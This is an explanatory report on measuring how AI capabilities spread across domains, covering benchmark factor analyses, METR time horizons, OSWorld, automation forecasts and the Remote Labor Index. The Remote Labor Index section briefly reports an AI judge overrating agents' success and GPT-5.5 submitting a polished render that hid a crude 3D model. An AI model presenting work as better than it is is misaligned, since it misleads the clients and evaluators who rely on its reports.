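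Some models do better or worse on particular benchmarks than their overall capability predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images. Epoch AI, which keeps the scale up to date, warns that a highly specialised model can get a low overall score even if it is very good in its own field.

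Models that rank high in one subject also tend to rank high in others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

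### Why models' abilities rise together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests.

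Several researchers have repeated the exercise with AI models taking the tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews an early study by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyse scores published by Artificial Analysis. *Messier* (2026) covers agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

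| Study | Data | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 versions of models, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| *Messier*, groups of benchmarks | 55 models, 5 kinds of agent task | 55% |
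| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *Messier*, separate benchmarks | Rankings of models on agent tasks | 25–34% |

The highest figure comes from the fewest models and tests, and the lowest comes from agent tasks, which are closer to real work. The lowest figure is probably an underestimate, because the researchers gave models an average rank on tests they hadn't taken, which weakens correlations. Even so, how well a model does on one kind of agent task seems to predict how well it does on another less reliably than one exam score predicts another.

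Zhu's study includes four benchmarks designed to imitate paid work. He hid each one in turn and predicted models' scores on it from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and a three-factor summary raised this only to 81%. But the eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, so this doesn't establish that academic tests alone can predict performance at work.

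Part of the common factor reflects progress over time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so skills will correlate strongly in a sample that spans several years even if they have nothing else in common. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's estimate, on a slightly different measure, fell from 75% to 60%, but his sample was too small to be sure the fall was real. Model size explains another part. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted scores for model size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

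The effect of shared training is harder to remove. Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping internet text, and that companies try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Two skills could improve together because every company works on both, even if progress on one doesn't improve the other.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill requires separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want many skills.

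Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent explanation. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in its data is being good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the models that fit this pattern best are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also found a general component and a second one that divides benchmarks by subject. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would make less sense if improving some skills automatically improved all the others.

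If the contingent account is right, machines can still surpass people at the hardest tasks, but only where someone pays for the work needed to get them there. People could keep their advantage for a long time in skills with few customers or little data.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is already breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. But the two groups had only eight and four models, respectively. Zhu's much larger sample, from July 2026, still supports a single factor, so there is little reason yet to think models are dividing into separate kinds of specialist.

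These studies compare models with each other, not with people, and a model's abilities can rise together while some remain far below the human level. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra came first at steering the simulated humanoid robot, as a common factor would predict, but it got no laundry into the washing machine.

The results also depend on which tests researchers include. *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study found three factors in language models while another found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to tests that cover too few kinds of ability. None of the studies in the table tested folding a shirt or calming an angry customer in person.

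### One ladder, or many?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of ranking minds on one scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. To give a mind a single score, someone has to decide how much each goal counts, such as how much recognising objects in a cluttered room matters compared with solving verbal puzzles. Equally sensible weightings might give the same system very different scores.

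The formula that Ho and colleagues use is also limited because it implies that a more capable test-taker should score higher on every benchmark. A person who loses to a model at theorem proving but beats it at laundry would have to rank both below and above it. A scale can therefore rank language models well even if it can't sensibly rank people alongside them.

AI combines superhuman ability with mistakes few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence". They don't count such mistakes as proof of low intelligence, since optical illusions fool people too. But they think people will probably keep some advantages as long as brains and machines have different designs.

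That prediction doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale. A different design is likely to produce uneven abilities, but all of them could still be above the human level. Chess programs win even though they sometimes play moves that look bizarre to experts.

Mitchell's version of the objection is about reliability. In people, skill at one kind of problem usually predicts skill at similar ones, but she argues that this isn't true of AI, whose abilities are "jagged". Several models did much worse on simple arithmetic problems when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many of her examples involve older models, but the best models of late 2026 were still inconsistent on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam.

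Models can have jagged abilities even if a strong common factor underlies their benchmark scores. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so odd mistakes largely cancel out. One model can beat another on every benchmark and still fail at a question that a child could answer. The averages are useful for choosing between models, but the odd mistakes matter more when deciding whether to let a machine do a job unsupervised.

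### When the last 5% sets the pace

Mitchell also objects that jobs are not collections of separate tasks, because workers have to understand how the tasks fit together and adapt when something changes. Even if a job did divide into separate tasks, a machine that did most of them well would still not be doing the whole job.

Suppose that a job takes a person 100 hours, and a machine can do 95% of it ten times faster:

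1. The machine's part falls from 95 hours to 9.5.
2. The other 5 hours still need a person, so the whole job takes 14.5 hours.
3. Dividing 100 by 14.5 gives a speed-up of about 7, not 10.
4. If the machine's part took no time at all, the job would still take 5 hours, so the speed-up can never be more than 20.

Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. If h is the share of the work that people still do and s is the speed-up on the rest, the overall speed-up is 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

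| Share that stays human | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| None | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

The last few per cent of the work done by people matters more as machines get faster. Reducing the human share from 5% to 1% raises the overall speed by a third if the machine is ten times faster than a person, and triples it if the machine is a hundred times faster.

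The sum measures how long the work takes, not how many people it employs. A person who is needed for only 5 hours can spend the other 95 on similar jobs, so an employer with a fixed amount of work might need only a twentieth as many people. Employers may also redesign the job to avoid the slow part. But the sum leaves out the time people spend checking the machine's work. Five hours of checking would cut the speed-up from 7 times to about 5 times.

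Mistakes can also hold up a job. Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent trends continue, the best language models will do 88 to 97% of text-based tasks acceptably by 2030. If a job consists of ten such tasks with independent outcomes, a model would do all ten acceptably between 28 and 74% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often correct them before anyone else sees the work.

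The tasks that remain may also be the hardest, since developers automate the easy ones first. If so, the time it took to automate the first 95% of a job is a poor guide to how long the last 5% will take. This is a weakness in the argument by extension, although it affects when machines will beat people at nearly all tasks more than whether they will.

### All tasks and all jobs

AI researchers have given very different dates for what sounds like the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a second group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

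| Survey year | Even odds of doing all tasks | Even odds of doing all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In all three surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task was more than sixty years from the date for every job, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation of labour requires businesses to adopt the machines. But the survey told both groups of respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

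Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but suggest that the wording had an effect or that respondents saw less connection between tasks and jobs than the definitions imply. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because respondents had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable before giving a date for all jobs. That would remind them of the hardest 5%, while "every task" is easy to imagine as a long list of ordinary tasks.

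Another difference in the question's wording changed the answers too. Researchers who were asked for the probability of human-level machines by a given year implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who were asked for the year matching a given probability implied a 50% chance within 17.

These forecasts date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers expected solving a Millennium Prize problem to be among the last milestones AI would reach, along with wiring a house and performing surgery. AI solved such a problem less than three years later, while people still wire houses and perform surgery. Experts may therefore be poor judges of which tasks AI will master last.

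The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey of a panel questioned in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, while superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expect it in 2047. After including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecast reaches a 50% chance in the late 2050s.

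The panel may be too cautious. Its experts expected the best model to complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The survey's definition of AGI also covers only non-physical work. A system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could meet this standard while people still did a tenth of those tasks in each occupation. If that tenth took up a tenth of the working time, automating the rest would make each job at most ten times faster.

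## How quickly are AI capabilities spreading from one domain to another?

How long people keep a lead depends partly on how quickly AI's gains in coding and mathematics reach other fields. The common factor in benchmark scores suggests that models' abilities tend to rise together, but it doesn't show how far one field trails another. To measure that gap, researchers need a single scale that works for writing code, driving a car and filling in an expense claim.

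The most widely used scale is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

### Computing a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Researchers assemble tasks that software can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
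2. They pay professionals to do most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. For the rest, they estimate the time.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. The researchers fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

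Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the curve predicts:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
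| 4 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

With this slope, the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is about a fifth of the horizon, or 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. Even within software, a horizon averages over tasks a model can do reliably and tasks it can't do at all, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

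### Nine benchmarks on one scale

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR examined whether other fields were following the same trend as software. Researchers took nine existing benchmarks with public scores and estimated how long people would need for the tasks.

AI time horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every 2 to 6 months. In computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

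A gap in task length converts into a lag in time:

1. A 50-fold gap is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 doublings.
2. At four months each, 5.6 doublings take about 23 months, so computer use was roughly two years behind software.
3. For gaps of 40-fold and 100-fold, the lag is 21 and 27 months.
4. At the self-driving rate of 20 months per doubling, closing a 50-fold gap would take more than nine years.

When AI capabilities in two fields double at the same rate, the field that started later never catches up with the other. The human standard doesn't keep rising in this way, so a constant lag only delays when machines reach it. A field where capabilities double slowly is therefore a bigger obstacle to human-level general intelligence than one where progress started late.

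METR could not say whether lagging fields would catch up or stall, since computer use was the only clear example of a field with short horizons. Its estimates of how long tasks take people were also rough. For one set of mathematics problems, a researcher timed himself and solved 24 out of 28. For self-driving, METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. It relied on reports from Tesla owners, who may turn the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks that Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead but doesn't publish the necessary data, so the 20-month figure may reflect Tesla's system more than self-driving in general.

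Some abilities don't have a meaningful time horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 16 hours. That length is a poor measure of the model's skill, because a long video isn't necessarily harder to understand when the answer may depend on only a few moments.

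### Computer use after 2024

Computer use has since tested whether AI can catch up in a field where it lags. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks that involve using web browsers, office programs and files on real computers. People completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12.2%.

Much of the early weakness came from agents' inability to click in the right place. They had clicked in the wrong place in more than three-quarters of a sample of failures, often after planning the right steps. Engineers could supply the missing skill with a separate model. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 23% alone and 51% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the right spot on the screen. Both results appear in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies scores that the benchmark's makers have checked.

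| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original study | 12.2% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1, a combination of models | 60.8% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, choosing from ten attempts at each task | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, a model specialised for computer use | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also write code | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, a general model | 86.0% |

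A system first passed the human score in December 2025, but only by a fraction of a point and with ten attempts at each task. During 2026, systems passed it by a clear margin with one attempt at each task.

The comparison with people is approximate. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes fixing about 300 faults in the benchmark, such as ambiguous instructions and websites that blocked automated visitors. The human score comes from the version before these repairs, and people might do better on the corrected tasks. Epoch AI adds that the benchmark doesn't represent most office work, where people use Windows and Microsoft Office, and that agents can do many of the tasks by writing scripts instead of using the graphical interface. Still, the rise in scores from 12% to about 90% in a little over two years shows that AI can start far behind in a field and improve very quickly.

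### Longer jobs at the computer

The original tasks were short, taking a person about two minutes at the median. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, built 108 harder ones with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses:

1. It reads the company's instructions and finds the right amounts in a jumble of receipts.
2. It checks them against emails and bank records.
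3. It finds the employee's details in an earlier report, because the instructions don't include them.
4. It notices a new email that arrives during the work and changes the claim.
5. It asks the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, at a cost of about $72 each. In the comparison by task length, no model finished a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes. The agents could usually click and code well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

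Epoch AI explains that a task counts as complete only if it passes every check, with about 27 checks per task on average. The same attempt can also get a partial score, which gives credit for each check passed. An agent that fills in an expense claim perfectly except for the account code gets most of the partial credit, but the company still can't pay the claim.

Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, and later models have done much better on both measures. According to Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a partial score of 77.9% and completed 41.7% of tasks, though Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completed 32%, and Claude Opus 5 completed 31% in a test by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in early September that the benchmark's makers had not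 updated their rankings since June, so most newer scores come from the companies that built the models.

These results allow a rough check of the two-year lag:

1. In March 2025, the horizon for computer use was about 2 minutes, or a fiftieth of 100 minutes.
2. By September 2026, 18 months later, 4.5 doublings at four months each would raise it to about 45 minutes.
3. With a horizon of 45 minutes and METR's average slope, a model should succeed at about 34% of tasks that take a person 1.6 hours.

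That is very close to the 31–32% in the more comparable runs, but the agreement is partly luck. The same calculation for June 2026 gives a horizon of about 27 minutes, which implies a success rate of at least 39% on tasks shorter than 45 minutes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of those. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks people find easy are often hard for agents, so length explains only part of a task's difficulty. Computer use seems to be advancing at about the rate METR measured in 2025, but people can't yet hand an afternoon's paperwork to an agent.

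### The 16-hour limit

In software, it is now hard to find tasks long enough to challenge the best models. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new set, models' time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. On the old set, the figures were 165 and 109 days, so the choice of tasks affects the measured speed.

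METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours would imply a 50% horizon of 15 or 16 hours, assuming the average slope, which is at the limit of what METR can reliably measure.

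Doublings of the time horizon also aren't equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

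METR's figures for three models fit this. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 113 days. Three estimates with wide margins of error can't establish a slowdown, but they suggest that the flat stretch made progress in 2024 look faster than it was. A doubling time of 113 days is still well under the seven-month average since 2019.

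In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), for which it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

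A skill can fail to spread even between closely related tasks, such as designing a test and writing its code, which the same researchers often do. This is probably because a program can check whether code works, which lets developers train on millions of attempts, but only an experienced person can judge whether a test is worth running. Naam makes a related criticism of task-length horizons in general, arguing that at OpenAI the length of real tasks AI can handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied.

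### Crashing waves and rising tides

METR measures AI progress mostly on tasks with a definite right answer. In the study of office tasks by Mertens and colleagues at MIT, experienced workers judged the results instead, and also estimated how long each task would take a person. The July 2026 version contains over 60,000 of the workers' evaluations.

Like METR, they plotted models' success rates against the time a person needs for each task. Crashing waves correspond to a steep curve, on which a model succeeds at nearly all short tasks and fails at nearly all long ones, so a modest improvement suddenly lets it complete a group of tasks it used to fail. A rising tide corresponds to a flat curve, on which success declines only gradually as tasks get longer.

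Mertens and colleagues measured the slope as the change in the log-odds of success when a task becomes ten times longer. They got −0.27 on their own data and −1.08 on METR's. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time at some length, the slopes imply:

| Data | Slope | Success on a task ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | −0.27 | 53% |
| METR's tasks | −1.08 | 34% |

On tasks that take about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Continuing that trend gives the projection for 2030:

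1. A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 70% means odds of 2.33 to 1. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.56 in 15 months.
2. The six years from mid-2024 to mid-2030 contain 4.8 such periods, and 1.56 multiplied by itself 4.8 times is about 8.4.
3. The odds would then be about 12.6 to 1, or a success rate of roughly 93%.

This is near the middle of the researchers' range of 88 to 97%. They project 85 to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's, and 78 to 91% for work better than that. They regard the forecast as an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same pace. Even if the trend continues, success rates close to 100% at average quality might not come before 2035.

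Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of office task models can do at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months. METR's doubling time is almost the same, at 89 days, but measured by the odds of success, models were improving nearly four times as fast on METR's tasks as on office work. The doubling times are similar because success falls more slowly with length on office tasks, so a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in length. If success on office tasks fell as steeply as on METR's, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates for this reason.

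The gains spread widely within office work. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations, and success rates ranged only from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The researchers left out purely physical tasks, so the repair figure covers tasks such as writing up an inspection rather than hands-on repairs.

### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. METR's collection includes tasks that take seconds, but removing the shortest ones changed the slope of its curve only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Most curves for individual models were no steeper than the combined one.

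They think the kind of task may be the most important cause. A program with one subtle bug fails its test, while a memo with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable. Length matters less when a long task has many good answers and small mistakes don't ruin the result.

The format of the study may also have flattened the curve. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the instructions limited answers to 700 words. A task that takes a person a week usually involves finding out what the problem is and who has the figures, so doing that part in advance leaves the model a much shorter job. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents had to find the information themselves and their success fell to zero on the longest tasks, which is consistent with this explanation.

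The steep curve is therefore probably the better guide to work that an agent must complete alone, while the flat curve is probably better for work that a person prepares and hands over in pieces. Machines could do most written tasks acceptably well before they can run a project.

### Faster progress, but not on every test

Epoch AI's study of whether progress has accelerated shows a similar divide between tests. Progress sped up on its index of general capability, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. On these, Epoch AI estimates that models that reason at length have improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds. On WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, a single straight line fitted the results best, which suggests that progress there has been steady.

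WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. Companies have concentrated their training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and not on working under these limits. If this explains the difference, reasoning models got better mainly at what their developers trained them to do. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

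In a later analysis of data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading score on its capability index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The rise since 2024 fits a straight line, with no sign of a second acceleration. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the leading score rose by about 15 points a year.

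METR's finding that the rate of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled can also be right, because METR's data included unreleased Anthropic models, while Epoch AI's index covers public models from every company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the increase at 1.5 to 2.8 times and reports METR's caution that Anthropic's index consists of easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Neither index can show whether the faster progress extends to work that can't be scored automatically.

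### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

Giving a model problems it has never seen is a more direct test of whether ability spreads. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, replaces static puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting.

GPT-6 Astra's reported scores on the test are 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in a shared one. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions, and it can also store notes or provide tools. The same model's score therefore depends heavily on what engineers build around it.

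Which score matters more depends on how general OpenAI's harness is. If it would work just as well on any unfamiliar problem, it is fair to count it as part of the system, as one would count a person's notebook. If engineers designed it with these games in mind, they deserve some of the credit for the 99.9% score. Chollet raises the same objection to treating a chess program's skill as intelligence. The shared harness is better for comparing models, but its scores may understate what a company could achieve with some effort.

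Jedi-7B had a similar effect on computer use when it more than doubled o3's score. In both cases, the model already had most of the ability, but it became useful in a new field only after someone built the right connection. Such connections can be cheap and quick to make, which helps explain how AI can go from failing to succeeding in a field within a year or two. But each one takes work, and in fields with few customers it may be a long time before anyone does it.

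### What the tests leave out

These benchmarks cover a small part of what people do. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that its nine benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. It expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The MIT study covers many more occupations, but it excludes tasks that require a series of conversations with other people or work in several programs. Neither study tests messy work that depends on years of experience in a particular workplace.

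The choice of tests probably makes the spread look faster than it is. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score, and researchers may also build them in fields that are about to progress, since a test on which every model scores zero for years attracts little interest. METR raises both possibilities but doesn't know how large the effect is, or whether it changes the rate of progress or only the starting point.

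Extending AI capabilities to a new field can require a lot of data from that field. XLANG Lab attributed the leading models' success at computer use in 2025 mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. Recording a screen is easy, and one recording can train models for thousands of offices. Recording a nurse's shift would be much harder, because patients would have to agree to it and much of what a nurse notices, such as a change in someone's breathing, never appears on a screen.

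## Can human-scale problems give people a lasting advantage?

A shortage of data is one reason to expect people to stay ahead on human-scale problems. People also know their own workplaces, learn to cope with results that take years to arrive, and serve customers who want to deal with a person. Any of these is a lasting advantage only if people are still better at the work after developers have had the time and money to catch up.

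### Learning from little data

Mordecki estimates that a person encounters 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, while a large model trains on about 10¹³. Someone who can learn a job from a few weeks of instruction seems to have an ability that machines lack.

The comparison looks different when many copies of a model share what it has learned. Each new accountant has to go through school and training, however many accountants there already are, but a model has to learn accounting only once:

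1. Suppose that copies of one model do the work of 100,000 people. Its 10¹³ words come to 10⁸ for each of those workers, about the least that a person needs.
2. If the copies do the work of 10 million people, the figure falls to 10⁶ words per worker, at most 1% of what a person needs.

For work that thousands of people do in much the same way, such as preparing tax returns, machines' poor data efficiency makes them expensive to train but doesn't give people a lasting advantage.

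Copying doesn't help when there are few or no examples to copy. A hospital may have seen only four patients with a rare disease, for instance, but a model can still apply what it learned elsewhere. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to colour the keys and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on its first try.

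Epoch AI got a worse result when the task depended on taste. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of the organisation's graphics and asked it to design a new one. It put too much information into the chart, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one. More generally, they found models weaker at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks such as coding. The keyboard may have been easier because a wrong guess about code usually produces an error, whereas a cluttered chart does not.

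People also go on learning at work. A model ordinarily doesn't, so it begins every job knowing no more than it did before the last one, unless somebody gives it a record. Developers have two main remedies:

- **Notes.** The model writes down what it has learned, and software puts the notes back into its input next time. The models that steered a simulated humanoid robot learned from practice in this way. Notes are cheap, but some skills are hard to put into words, including knowing when a chart is too crowded.
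- **Further training.** Developers can change the parameters using local data. Mordecki proposes that mathematics departments install their own language models for this purpose, independent of the commercial ones. The danger is that new training can overwrite old skills, a problem that engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

People's advantage in learning from little data looks temporary for knowledge that many workers need. It is unclear whether the advantage will last for knowledge that exists in only one workplace, because nobody yet knows whether notes and further training can teach a model what a person learns in six months on the job.

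### Context and untidy work

METR timed skilled professionals on its software tasks, but they had never seen the projects before. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and thinks their times probably overestimate how long an expert takes in everyday work. Suppose a contractor needs two hours to fix a fault in an unfamiliar program, and the person who maintains the program needs 15 minutes. METR would count this as a two-hour task. A model that can barely complete it has matched two hours of the contractor's work but only 15 minutes of the maintainer's.

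METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with software. Code can pass every test and still be hard for colleagues to understand or change.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* applies this stricter kind of judgement to complete projects. It contains 240 projects from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, 3D models and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and about $630. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good.

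When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third involved missing parts, such as a video that stopped early. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe (2026), citing Anthropic's figures in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

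The score doubled four times in about 13 months, from 2.5% to 41.3%. That pace can't last, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%. Some of the rise came from a better set-up. The original tests allowed each agent $30 of computing per project, while the July tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The July tests also added a second agent, which criticised the first one's work until the second agent approved it or the money ran out. An employer could do the same, so the July tests are a fair measure of what machines can deliver, but they overstate how much the models themselves improved.

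People have to evaluate the projects. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent judge them, the agent estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still poor at operating that kind of software.

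The index also shows that models' success did not fall as projects got longer, which gives little support to the idea that long jobs are the safest for people. Models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

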